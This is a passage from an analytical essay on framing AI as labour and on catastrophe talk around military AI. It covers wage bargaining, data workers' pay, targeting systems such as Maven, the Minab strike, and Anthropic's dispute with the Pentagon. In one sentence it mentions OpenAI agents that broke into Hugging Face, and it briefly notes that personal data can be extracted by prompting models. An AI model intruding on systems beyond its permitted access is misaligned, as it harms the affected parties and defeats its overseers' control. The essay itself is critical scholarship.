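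The calculation assumes that the millionth AI researcher is about as useful as the first. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this won't hold in fields such as drug development, where everyone has to wait for slow experiments. The calculation also leaves out who employs the AI researchers, but someone who counts AI as labour can still ask who owns it. MacAskill and Moorhouse address this elsewhere in the paper, where they list a takeover by the people who control superintelligence among the main dangers and call for data centres and chip production to be spread across several democracies.

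### The missing employer

Most people who describe AI as a supply of workers are less careful. In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years (Fortune, 2026). The forecast doesn't mention the employers who would decide whether to dismiss workers. Mitra, in *AI as politic of class exploitation*, objects that such talk imagines a race of "humans vs. machines" in which history determines what technology companies do. People who accept this story can only ask how society should adapt, and anyone who questions the direction of the race looks like an opponent of progress.

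Suppose two insurance firms buy the same program, which halves the time it takes to process a claim. One firm dismisses half its clerks, while the other keeps them all and shortens their working week. The technology is identical, so the dismissals must have some other cause, most obviously the managers' decision to make them.

Managers at the first firm might answer that they had no choice, because a rival with lower costs would have taken their customers. They may be right, and a forecaster who leaves out the employer may be describing this pressure rather than hiding anyone's guilt. But firms compete under laws on dismissal, working hours and tax, which legislatures can change, so the critics are right that job losses are not a natural event, even where no single employer could have prevented them.

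Mitra adds that engineers choose what to automate. He imagines inventors who build a poor imitation of a carriage driver instead of replacing the horse-drawn carriage with a car. The real driver has to stay on board to correct its mistakes, and the carriage goes no faster. The analogy fits a chatbot whose drafts take as long to correct as to write, but it is less apt for an agent that finishes the job.

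### Workers out of sight

Marx used the term "commodity fetishism" for the habit of crediting things with what people do. A fetish, in the religious sense, is an object that people have made and then treat as if it had powers of its own, and Marx thought that buyers and sellers treat goods in much the same way. A shirt's twenty-dollar price depends on dealings between people, such as what wage the machinists will accept and what the factory's owner can get away with charging. The shopper sees none of these people, and the price seems to be a property of the shirt itself, like its color.

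*The Fetish of Autonomy*, Richard Kirk's essay in the geography journal Antipode, applies the idea to AI. Kirk argues that AI seems to act on its own because the workers behind it are out of sight. They label images, decide which posts break a platform's rules, and score chatbots' answers for accuracy and offensiveness. Their judgements go into the model, and customers then admire the model's intelligence. Kirk also counts what Marx called dead labour, meaning past work stored up in machines. For a language model, this includes the books, articles and forum posts it was trained on. The companies did not pay most of the people who wrote these.

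In *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) surveyed 134 data workers in Kenya in December 2025, sending ten questions through a local workers' collective's messaging channel. The most common pay was between $200 and $300 a month, compared with a national average of $540, and about half the respondents worked 40 to 60 hours a week. Sixty saw graphic content every day, and those who saw more of it earned no more than the others.

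The sample is not representative, since people who join a workers' collective may have worse jobs than those who don't, or may be angrier about them. The national average is also a high benchmark in a country where 67 percent of people aged 15 to 34 are unemployed, according to a figure Wilson and colleagues cite. For many respondents, the alternative to $250 a month was probably much less than $540. This doesn't make the pay fair, but it helps explain why companies can find people who accept it.

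Documents from the employers support the same conclusion. Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, helped five moderators in Kenya and Nigeria request their files under the European Union's data protection law, which applies to firms that send personal data into Europe. Four of them received a contract or letter of appointment. The outsourcing company Teleperformance had hired one moderator as a Swahili customer service representative, for 30,000 shillings a month, or about $230. A description of the job at Sama, another contractor, did not include the words "content moderation", and Sama's secrecy agreement bound workers for five years after they left. Five people are too few to represent an industry, and the two papers are not fully independent because the labour organiser Mophat Okinyi is an author of both. But contracts are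 better evidence than recollections, and these show that employers sometimes deliberately conceal the labour Kirk calls "hidden".

Pay for data work varies widely within rich countries. In the United States, the Alphabet Workers Union (2025) and its partners surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15. The median wage was $15 an hour, and only 30 percent said they were paid for time spent waiting for tasks. Yet in *I've Seen Enough* (2025), 58 percent of 19 American content moderators earned at least $90,000 a year. By October 2026 recruiters were offering lawyers $400 an hour to teach and grade models (PYMNTS, *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, 2026), which is more than the most common monthly wage in the Kenyan survey.

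These fees support Kirk's claim that AI still depends on human judgement, because no company would pay them otherwise, but they count against his suggestion that the industry always devalues that judgement. AI companies seem to pay what it takes to get the people they need, which is very little where people have few alternatives. For some of the professionals, the work is also a last resort. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) finds that the people who train the models include workers facing layoffs and recent graduates who can't get a job.

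Kirk goes too far when he calls the picture of AI as an autonomous force "factually wrong". A product can need people to make it and still run without them. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had learned from a vast amount of human work, but no person was entering their commands. Kirk himself allows that AI might one day do even the hidden labour. He expects this to lead either to a "hellscape" of extreme inequality or to a socialist settlement with a universal basic income. His political argument would therefore still apply if AI replaced data workers, even though his description of AI would then be wrong.

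### Automation since the 1950s

Some companies have sold human work as AI. Resnikoff writes in *Contesting the Idea of Progress* that French supermarkets boasted of using AI to catch shoplifters, when workers in Madagascar were watching the footage for 90 to 100 euros a month. American fast-food chains used an "AI-driven" drive-through ordering system, but workers in the Philippines handled more than 70 percent of the orders.

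The historian Jason Resnikoff thinks employers have told this kind of story since the years after the Second World War, when a vice president of the Ford Motor Company coined the word "automation". Ford was installing new machinery while fighting its unions, and the word made both seem like the natural development of industry. Its meaning stayed vague. Managers used it for machines that replaced people, but just as often for changes that made people work faster at worse jobs.

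Firms bought computers to save on clerical wages, but they replaced skilled secretaries with large numbers of poorly paid women who punched data into cards. They ended up with more clerical workers than before, doing duller work faster. In meatpacking, "automation" meant power tools. The packinghouse workers' union accepted them in exchange for somewhat better retirement benefits and the right to transfer, and advised members who lost their jobs to retrain. Its president later said the training had only made people "unemployed at a higher level of skill". Meatpacking still needs a lot of labour, but much of it is no longer unionised.

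Resnikoff blames the unions' weakness partly on the word "automation". At a meeting of senior officials from ten large unions in 1957, Sylvia Gottlieb of the Communications Workers of America warned that the labour movement might look like "weepers" if it complained about automation, and recommended that unions also acknowledge its tremendous benefits. Officials who believed that machines were about to abolish industrial labour did not fight hard over the speed of the assembly line.

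He claims that "AI" now serves the same purpose for employers. Film studios, for example, could split a screenwriter's work between people who write prompts and people who polish the results, and pay both less. He also argues that software does the work itself poorly but is very effective at supervising workers, since it can time every task and report every pause. A survey that Salaam presented for the Communications Workers of America gives this last point some support. Call-centre workers linked AI tools to faster work, closer monitoring and more stress, but they were more satisfied with their jobs when the tools helped them find information. As Resnikoff would expect, the technology did not determine the result, but not every employer used it to make work worse.

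One of Resnikoff's own cases also counts against his advice that unions should refuse to be impressed. The dockworkers' union on the American west coast took the employers' claims about container shipping seriously and accepted containers in exchange for generous retirement benefits. The deal was bad for the younger dockers it excluded, but the members it covered did better than the meatpackers. Containers did eliminate most of the work of loading ships by hand.

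The history is a good reason to ask what an employer means by "AI", but it is a weaker guide to how many people will keep their jobs. Punched-card computers created clerical work because they couldn't read handwritten forms, so every new machine needed a roomful of women to enter its data. An AI agent that can read the form and write the reply doesn't need those clerks.

### Lower wages without replacement

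The critics' best economic argument is that employers gain bargaining power when they can threaten to replace workers with AI, whether or not AI can actually replace anyone. Blix and Glimmer emphasize the "able" in "replace-able", because even a mediocre substitute strengthens the employer's position. IKEA's furniture, for example, often doesn't survive a second move, but it took customers from better carpenters because it was so much cheaper. Blix and Glimmer compare talk of AI workers to the meetings at which managers warn employees that they will lose their jobs if they join a union. Most employees who attend these meetings keep their jobs but ask for less afterward.

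In an invented example, a worker produces goods worth 100 an hour and could earn 20 elsewhere. The employer gets nothing if the post stays empty, so hiring the worker leaves the two of them 80 better off in total. If they split this gain equally, the worker gets 40 on top of the 20, for a wage of 60, and the employer keeps the other 40.

Now the employer can get an AI tool that would do the job badly and bring in 50 an hour after costs. The worker is still twice as productive, so replacing them makes no sense, but the employer needs them less. The joint gain from employing the worker is now only 30, which is the 100 they produce minus the 20 and the 50 that each side could get without the other. Half of that is 15, so the wage falls to 35 and the employer keeps 65 without using the tool. In general, the wage is half the sum of the output and the worker's alternative, minus half the employer's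 alternative. Each improvement of 2 in the tool therefore lowers the wage by 1, until the tool nets 80 and the employer no longer gains anything by keeping the worker.

The wage depends on what the two sides believe the tool would bring in. If it would really bring in only 10 but both expect 50, the wage is still 35. It would have been 55 if they had known the true figure, so the exaggeration moves 20 from the worker to the employer. Mitra makes this point when he writes that speculation about productivity can lower pay even if the tools save no time.

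But exaggerating what AI can do doesn't always weaken workers. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would soon read scans better than they could. An essay in The Nation cites this to argue that merely promoting automated radiology weakens skilled workers. If so, it should have lowered radiologists' pay. Instead, Deena Mousa reported in Works in Progress in 2025 that the average American radiologist earned $520,000, about 48 percent more than in 2015. Hospitals were short of radiologists and could not legally or safely leave scans to the software, so everyone knew the threat was empty. Talk of replacement should do the most damage where employers could plausibly act on it and workers have no better job available.

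The example also leaves out that the worker may use the tool. Suppose it raises the worker's output from 100 to 150, while still giving the employer 50 if the worker leaves. The wage then returns to 60, because the larger output exactly offsets the weaker bargaining position. The employer's share rises from 40 to 90, however, so the worker may still feel cheated. Amodei had moved towards this more hopeful picture by May 2026. He suggested that if AI does 90 percent of a job, people will do the other 10 percent and become ten times as productive, though Fortune (2026) notes his caveat that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies. Whether AI lowers wages therefore depends on whether it does more to help workers or to give employers an alternative to them, and this may differ between jobs.

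### What has happened to jobs

If employers were already using AI as a general substitute for people, employment should be falling in the jobs that AI does best. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen did not find this across the workforce. But among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, employment was 19 percent below that of their peers.

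In October, the Banque de France similarly reported that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. It found no discernible fall in total employment, so French firms seem to have hired fewer beginners rather than dismissed staff. Statistics Canada, by contrast, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Young Canadians were getting fewer jobs even in occupations where AI can do little, so much of the fall must have another cause, such as a weak economy.

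The three studies fit neither side very well. They don't show the mass unemployment that Amodei predicted, although his five years are not up. But if AI is behind even part of the gap for young workers, Kirk is wrong that it only hides and devalues human work, because graduates whom nobody hires are not doing hidden labour. The pattern also supports the critics' complaint about the missing employer. An employer who stops recruiting has made a decision, but it is easy to overlook because nobody loses a job and there is no announcement to protest.

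The wage argument is harder to test with studies of this kind, since it predicts lower pay and not fewer jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), an earlier paper by the same Stanford economists, provides the best evidence. It used records from the payroll company ADP and found that employers had adjusted mainly through the number of young people they employed, and much less through pay. This is close to the opposite of what Blix and Glimmer expect. The effect on pay may come later, because firms rarely cut the pay of people they already employ, and weaker bargaining power would first show up in smaller raises. A better test would compare starting salaries for the same job at firms that could and could not use an AI substitute. Until somebody does this, the effect is something that can happen but has not been shown to be happening on a large scale.

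Official statistics are not much help in detecting AI's effect on employment. The American unemployment survey provides little information about particular occupations, such as computer programming, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026). Data on weekly claims for unemployment benefit are available sooner, but they exclude independent contractors and people who have not recently had a job, the groups in which an effect would probably appear first.

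### Bargaining over the substitute

Unions and legislators also describe AI as labour when they demand protection for workers, so the description doesn't always help employers. Liz Shuler, president of the American trade union federation AFL-CIO, told the National Press Club that a big bank expected AI to displace 7 percent of workers over the next few years, according to People's World's *Voters trust unions over corporations to deal with AI*. That is more than 11 million people in a workforce of 163 million, and Shuler cited the forecast as a reason to act.

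The actors' union SAG-AFTRA has gone further and bargained for limits on the substitute itself. Film studios agreed not to use AI-generated characters unless "they bring unique value to a production". The exception is wide, but the clause addresses the cause of the lower wage in the wage example. If a contract forbids the employer to use the tool, the employer's alternative falls from 50 back to nothing, and the wage goes back up to 60. To ask for such a clause, the union has to say openly that synthetic performers can compete with real ones, so it would have trouble justifying the clause if it agreed with the critics that this competition is an illusion.

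The frame also does not seem to make people resigned. Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (2026) describes a poll of lower-wage American workers in which 49 percent thought they could lose their jobs to AI, and 70 percent were in favour of halting work on AI capable of wiping out many jobs. These people had heard the forecasts and did not conclude that they must adapt. Mitra's fear that talk of machines taking jobs will silence objections looks exaggerated, at least among those with the most to lose. The lesson of Resnikoff's history is narrower than he thinks. Unions suffered when they believed that a change was inevitable, and a person can believe that AI is a substitute for workers without believing that the change is inevitable.

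Executives also use the frame to make demands, though different ones. Amodei has used his job forecast to argue for a progressive tax, possibly aimed at the profits of AI companies, and Fortune (2026) quotes his warning to billionaires that they will otherwise get a version "designed by a mob". Such a tax could pay for a great deal, but employers would still decide whom to replace, and those workers would be compensated afterwards. A union contract gives workers a say in the decision. Many American workers already have some protection of this kind against automated management and surveillance. In a survey by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2026), Black, Hispanic and younger workers were more likely than others to report it.

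The frame has been less useful to the people who train AI. A limit on synthetic actors doesn't help a moderator in Nairobi, who is unlikely to be seen as a victim of AI and needs an honest job title, a living wage and a copy of the contract. Tighanimine and colleagues had to use a privacy law from another continent to get the contracts, and one of their five moderators never received one.

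## Catastrophe talk and the military use of AI

Armies buy AI to do work that used to need many people, such as sifting drone footage, transcribing intercepted phone calls and suggesting targets. Critics make two complaints about warnings of AI catastrophe. The first is that talk of weapons AI might someday help to build draws attention away from the military work it already does. The second is that talk of extinction and of an arms race with China gives armies an excuse to adopt AI faster and test it less. Only the first is a claim about distraction, since the warnings could speed up military adoption even if everyone were paying attention to it.

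### Hypothetical weapons and actual targets

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that the debate about AI and national security focused on whether a model might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. As a result, it neglected what armies call ISTAR (intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance), which means finding people and things to attack. Israel's army had already used AI systems called Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy for this in Gaza, where many civilians died. None of the three is a foundation model, the general-purpose kind behind chatbots, but contractors were offering foundation models for similar work. One company, Primer, advertised a platform that would automatically write targeting reports from public sources.

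The best evidence Khlaaf and colleagues offer is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. They trace these thresholds to the fear that very large models would help people make weapons of mass destruction. In 2024 almost no model had reached the higher threshold, so the rule didn't cover the models that armies were using. A small model built to pick out people in surveillance data would never be covered, because the threshold depends on how much computing was used to train a model, whatever its purpose.

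Khlaaf and colleagues would regulate data instead. AI companies train their models on personal information, some of it bought from data brokers, and an army can use the same details as an advertiser to find a person. Attackers can extract some of this information just by prompting a model. The paper therefore suggests that governments may have to remove personal data from training sets and keep military systems separate from commercial models, which a regulator focused only on nerve gas would not think to do.

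The paper shows that the rules have a gap, but not what caused it. A government has good reason to stop other people making nerve gas and little reason to limit its own targeting, so it might have left ISTAR out of the rules even if nobody had mentioned biological weapons. Khlaaf and colleagues leave this possibility open when they wonder whether the omission was deliberate. The same executive order also addressed military AI by commissioning a separate memorandum on national security, which the White House published in October 2024 with a list of forbidden uses, such as removing humans from decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

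President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. If worry about hypothetical weapons had been keeping rules on targeting off the agenda, revoking the order should have made some room for them. Instead, by 2026 the Pentagon was refusing to accept any restrictions on how it used a supplier's model. This is only one case, and the worry outlived the order, but the refusal suggests that the government did not want such rules in the first place.

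### How many deaths are acceptable

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) makes the complaint about faster adoption, starting from nuclear engineering. An engineer can estimate how often a machine will kill someone but can't call it safe until somebody has decided how many deaths are acceptable. The risk threshold is the level of risk above which someone has to act.

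Their model is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project, moved to commercial nuclear power, and helped found the probabilistic study of risk. *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (Starr, 1981) proposed two figures for the risk that a plant may impose on a person. The upper bound was a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year, about the same as the routine risks that people accept. Among a million people, that would mean 100 deaths a year. The lower figure was a much stricter target for designers, and the gap between the two allowed for errors in the estimates.

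Khlaaf and West give this lower target as "10⁻⁸ (0.1 deaths/yr/million)", but the two forms disagree. A risk of 10⁻⁸ among a million people comes to 0.01 deaths a year, or one in a century, while 0.1 deaths a year is one in a decade. The abstract of Starr's original paper contains the same mismatch, so Khlaaf and West copied it correctly. Solomon and Nelson (1982), in *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, list the target as 10⁻⁸ and note that it is 10,000 times stricter than the upper limit. The 0.1 should therefore be 0.01. (They also thought a range that wide might defeat the purpose of having a number.)

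According to Khlaaf and West, Starr also held that technologists in a democracy should only measure risks, leaving elected representatives and regulators to decide what the public will tolerate. He thought a country behaves like an autocracy if it lets experts decide or if it only adds up total harm. On what he called the individual scale, disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each, because the burden on one person keeps growing. In his view, autocrats and armies give more weight to society as a whole because they want the regime to survive, whereas democracies use both scales. Khlaaf and West believe that AI companies and safety organisations have now taken over the decision and weigh the deaths of individuals against the survival of the nation.

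The history of nuclear power is less tidy than this. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), also calls setting such limits a "predominantly social and political task". But in 1954 Congress gave regulators the job of providing "adequate protection" and left them to work out what it meant. Nobody had a method for calculating the risk of an ordinary American reactor until 1975. The NRC settled its safety goals only in 1986, seven years after the accident at Three Mile Island, when Americans had been living near commercial reactors for almost three decades.

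Technologists also proposed limits on risk, as well as measuring it. An expert committee drafted the first trial goals in 1980, and industry bodies put forward their own, including the Electric Power Research Institute, which Starr had founded. In his 1981 paper, Starr himself proposed how many deaths the public should accept. Solomon and Nelson compared about 90 such proposals and found little consensus. The suggested limits on how often a reactor core might melt differed by a factor of 9,000, and very different numbers could have equally plausible justifications.

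The nuclear industry also built first and argued about thresholds later, so AI developers haven't abandoned a settled democratic practice. Khlaaf and West are still right that a threshold is worth having. Once the NRC published a number, critics could say that it was too high or that a particular plant failed to meet it. Nobody can do that for a targeting system whose acceptable error rate is secret or doesn't exist.

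### New meanings for "safety" and "red-teaming"

Khlaaf and West argue that without an agreed threshold, AI companies were free to redefine the terms engineers use when they prove they have met one. In engineering, a safe system doesn't do intolerable harm to people or its surroundings, even when it works as intended. AI developers often use "safety" to mean alignment, or limits on what a model will do for a malicious user. But a targeting model could be perfectly aligned with the wishes of the officers using it and still send a missile to the wrong building because its map is out of date.

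Traditionally, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The threshold comes first, and the case shows that the system meets it. Khlaaf and West object that Google DeepMind's rules for its most advanced models use a safety case to help set the threshold. Other laboratories promise to show that their models will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", but they don't say how large or how likely. A common engineering scale sets numerical limits. At its lowest level, a protective system may fail up to one in ten times it is needed, and at its highest, no more than one in 10,000.

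The meaning of "red-teaming" has changed in a similar way. In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack on an organisation to find out whether its staff notice and respond. In AI, the word usually means trying to get harmful answers out of a model. Khlaaf and West think an army learns very little from this, because the testers don't know where and how soldiers will use the model. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, rather than vehicles in general. High scores on general puzzles likewise don't show that a model can translate an Arabic phone call.

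Khlaaf and West report that Israel used foundation models to transcribe and translate intercepted calls, although such models were known to be poor at Arabic. Another Israeli program estimated how many civilians were in an area from mobile phone signals, so it missed people whose phones were off and children without phones. Such errors accumulate, so if an army relies on four steps in a row, each right 95 percent of the time and with independent errors, the whole chain is right only 81 percent of the time.

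Khlaaf and West also say that neural networks can't solve tasks outside their training data. That claim is hard to maintain now that a model has succeeded on new Olympiad problems, but their argument about testing doesn't depend on it. A model that can do more kinds of tasks can also fail in more ways, and a tester who doesn't know what the model will be used for will miss most of those failures.

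They are less convincing when they suggest that the new vocabulary helped get unsafe systems approved. They name no official who accepted a system because a company had red-teamed it. They do criticise the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which was meant to work out how to assess foundation models for military use. It relied on general tests of ability and ended with the creation of a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". This is good evidence that the Pentagon neglected its traditional tests, but impatience would explain that neglect just as well as confusion over words would.

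Khlaaf and West also cite Vice President JD Vance, who said in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and that building things such as "reliable power plants" would. They point out that power plants are reliable because of safety engineering, and blame the AI industry for making safety sound like something else. A simpler explanation is that Vance dislikes rules that slow down construction. If so, he would have objected even more to safety as nuclear engineers understand it.

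### The arms-race argument

Khlaaf and West's main charge is that fear of losing to China, combined with fear of extinction, makes any ordinary risk look small. In an invented example, officials believe that defeat by a rival with better AI would kill ten million people, and that buying a targeting system now, instead of testing it for two more years, lowers the chance of defeat by one in a thousand. By these estimates, buying it now saves 10,000 lives on average. Even if the untested system kills 2,000 people by mistake, buying it still seems to save 8,000. Nobody can check either estimate, so an official who wants the system can always find numbers that justify it.

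The result depends on which catastrophe the officials fear. If they think hastily built AI might escape control and kill everyone, the same arithmetic favors slowing down. A warning of extinction supports a race only if one adds, as the companies usually do, that somebody worse will build the AI anyway. People can fear losing the race without fearing extinction, or the reverse, though Khlaaf and West treat the two fears as a single pretext. Vance wants to win the race and has little patience with warnings of extinction. Trump, who dismissed the alarm of September 2026, seems to take the same view.

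The argument fits Amodei much better. He believes both that AI could be catastrophic and that democracies must keep the lead in it. In 2024 his company partnered with Palantir, a contractor that makes data-analysis software for armies and spies, to supply its Claude models to American defence and intelligence agencies. The belief in a race would help explain why a company so worried about AI would supply it to an army, though money could also be a reason. But Amodei also called for a slowdown in September 2026, so even he doesn't think the race justifies unlimited speed.

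### Military AI before the warnings

The American military wanted AI long before officials talked about extinction, which is a problem for both complaints. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who has followed the subject since the 1980s, described its history to Hendrix (2021) in *AI and National Security*. Under President Reagan, the Strategic Computing Initiative aimed to put AI into every part of the armed forces. The Defense Innovation Board followed in 2016, and Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, began soon afterwards. In March 2021 the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, recommended far more spending, two years before the letter calling for a pause appeared.

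Suchman's criticism of that commission shows that the argument for military AI worked well without appealing to rogue machines. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission, and its members came from technology companies, defence and intelligence agencies, and universities with military funding. Schmidt called them "a representative team of America". The members assumed that the United States would be secure only if it dominated other countries, and that dominance required AI. Suchman replied that the country already spent as much on defence as the next ten military powers combined, and that its search for dominance might be creating some of its enemies. She also noticed that the commission treated every weakness in existing AI as a reason to invest more.

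The commission warned that AI would cut the time for decisions in war "from minutes to seconds". Suchman saw this as a reason to negotiate limits that would give people time to think, but the commission concluded that the United States needed more automation, which would shorten that time further. She thinks arms races in general work this way, because describing them as natural events attracts the investment that creates them.

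This account explains persuasively how fear of a threat can help to create it, but the threat it describes is China. Hendrix suggested in the interview that some of the commission's thinking probably came from works such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which explored the idea that the first nation to build a superintelligence would be unconquerable. If so, fear of China and fear of AI had a common source before 2021. But neither of them offered evidence that the commissioners had used the book, and military leaders could want better weapons than China's without Bostrom's influence.

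Extinction talk could still have sped up a programme that it didn't start. The best evidence for this is the history of the AI safety institutes. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, at the height of official interest in catastrophe, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American AI Safety Institute set up a task force on AI and national security in November 2024. So bodies created partly out of fear of catastrophe came to work more closely with the security services. But testing models for dangerous abilities is very different from using them to choose targets, and Khlaaf and West don't identify any weapon that an army bought sooner as a result.

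### Asteroids and Star Wars

In an older case, critics accused scientists of using a threat to humanity to promote weapons. In the 1980s the Strategic Defense Initiative, nicknamed Star Wars, planned to shield the United States from nuclear missiles, partly with weapons in space. When the Cold War ended, its scientists needed a new target for their weapons. Time's *Look Out*, an article from the early 1990s, reports the suspicion that they were using the threat from asteroids and comets as an excuse to revive their jobs.

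In *Colliding Worlds* (2007), Felicity Mellor, who studies how scientists communicate, argued that astronomers had helped the Star Wars scientists. The astronomers worried about putting weapons in space, but they kept meeting these scientists to discuss how to stop an asteroid. Mellor thinks the astronomers' own story drew them in, because a story in which only technology can save civilisation from an asteroid needs a weapon. Her explanation doesn't require anyone to be insincere, which makes it a better model for critics of AI warnings than the suspicion that Time reported.

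The astronomers were right about the danger, though. In a 1994 article, Sagan and Ostro estimated that an asteroid about 1.5 kilometres across would strike with the energy of 100,000 megatons of TNT and probably kill more than a billion people. They also pointed out that learning more about the risk was very cheap. Both points held whether or not the asteroid threat also kept some bomb designers employed.

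Carl Sagan also argued for caution about deflecting asteroids, because a country that can push one away from the Earth can also push one towards it. According to Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, the idea goes back to the early 1960s, and Sagan made it better known in the 1990s. In 2022 NASA, a civilian agency, crashed an unarmed spacecraft into an asteroid to change its course. The philosopher Toby Ord has written that humanity handles asteroid risk better than any other existential risk.

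NASA's test shows that a government can accept a warning and turn down the weapons that come with it. This doesn't refute Mellor, whose claim was about how weapons in space came to seem respectable. Turning down the weapons will be harder with AI, because a telescope that finds asteroids can't be used as a weapon, while the model that a safety researcher studies may also be used to choose targets.

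### Benjamin on technology and war

In 1930 the German critic Walter Benjamin reviewed *War and Warrior*, a book of essays in which Ernst Jünger and other nationalists celebrated the experience of the First World War. Benjamin argued that capitalism produces more machines, power and speed than society can put to good use. Because the public has no say in what technology is for, the surplus is used for war. Jünger's circle concealed this by treating war as destiny and by writing about heroism when gas and shells had made it largely irrelevant.

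In *L'Intelligence Artificielle, c'est la Guerre* (2026), David Berry sees the same mysticism in today's talk of superintelligence. He calls existential risk discourse the "doom-fetishist counterpart" to enthusiasm for AI. He thinks enthusiasts and alarmists both treat the technology as a force with its own destiny. He wants what Benjamin called "co-determination", which Berry takes to include society's right to refuse a technology altogether. Ethics boards don't provide this, because they discuss how to use a system after somebody else has decided to build it.

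Berry presents the essay as a reading of AI in general and says that AI's military uses deserve their own detailed study. His examples are mostly civilian, such as coding assistants and a system in Utah that renews prescriptions without a doctor. The comparison with Jünger is also strained, because Jünger's circle welcomed the catastrophe they wrote about, whereas people who warn of extinction want to prevent it. Those who would ban superintelligence are demanding the right of refusal that Berry finds missing.

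Benjamin's own example counts against the claim that fear of the future hides the present. In 1930 he predicted a gas war that would abolish the distinction between soldiers and civilians, which was then speculation. The next war did kill civilians in enormous numbers, though air forces used explosives and fire instead of gas. Benjamin was still thinking about the society around him when he made the prediction, because he was trying to explain why that society would produce such a war.

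### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, now a targeting system that Palantir supplies, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

The cause is in dispute. Newsweek describes press reports, based on accounts from American officials, that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know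 what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

If the officials are right about the old intelligence, Minab is an example of a confusion that Suchman described in 2021. People call a weapon precise because it hits the point they aim at, but this doesn't make them better at deciding where to aim. She compared the problem to sorting pictures. Cats and dogs are stable categories that people can label reliably, whereas "combatant" and "civilian" are not, and more training data won't make them so. Listing a school's address as something else in an old file is a simpler mistake, which better software might catch or might pass on faster.

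A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Many officers can work at once, so the rate doesn't prove that anyone rushed. The obvious questions are how many people reviewed the targets and how many minutes they spent on each. Khlaaf and West would also ask what error rate the Pentagon had decided to accept. None of these figures is public. People chose the system and approved the strikes, so blaming the AI could suit the officials, much as critics think the word "rogue" suited OpenAI.

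The Minab strike supports the argument for thresholds much better than it supports the distraction claim. Journalists reported the strike and investigated its causes in the same year that extinction was widely covered in the news. The public still doesn't know some things because the Pentagon hasn't disclosed them. Khlaaf and West themselves observe that corporate secrecy and military classification together keep these systems from independent scrutiny, which explains the public's ignorance more directly than anything Coxon wrote on X.

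### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Critics can point out that Anthropic, a company known for its fear of AI, supplied a model that reportedly ran in a targeting system during a war, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, couldn't say what the model had done there. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, but these limits don't help its case much. If Amodei is right that a human made the decision, the strike on Minab would have complied with both. Mass surveillance of people who aren't American would also comply, and it is a large part of the intelligence work that Khlaaf and colleagues say the debate has ignored.

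But the government refused to accept any restrictions and penalized Anthropic for asking by designating it a supply-chain risk, a label that Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage government systems. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

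A company that talked about safety only to win military contracts would have dropped the two conditions when it began to lose contracts over them. Khlaaf and West describe an industry whose loose talk of safety helps an army adopt AI too quickly, but in this dispute the army treated the company's safety conditions as a defect in the product.

It isn't clear whose side Starr would have taken. He thought technologists had no business deciding which risks the country should run, and Anthropic's engineers were trying to do that as well as measure the risks. The Pentagon at least answers to elected politicians, but it offered no public threshold to replace the company's conditions. Congress could settle the matter by writing limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance into law, which would satisfy Starr's principle and wouldn't depend on a contractor's conscience.

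### Threat talk as a case for restraint

People have also used warnings of catastrophe to argue against weapons. In the 1980s Suchman and her colleagues at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto organised Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which at first campaigned against automating the command of nuclear weapons. They were warning about a disaster that had not happened, and their target was a military programme of the day. The Future of Life Institute, which later organised the pause letter, feared superintelligence but also paid attention to military AI. In 2015 it published an open letter that called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, warned of a global arms race in AI and concluded that nobody should start one.

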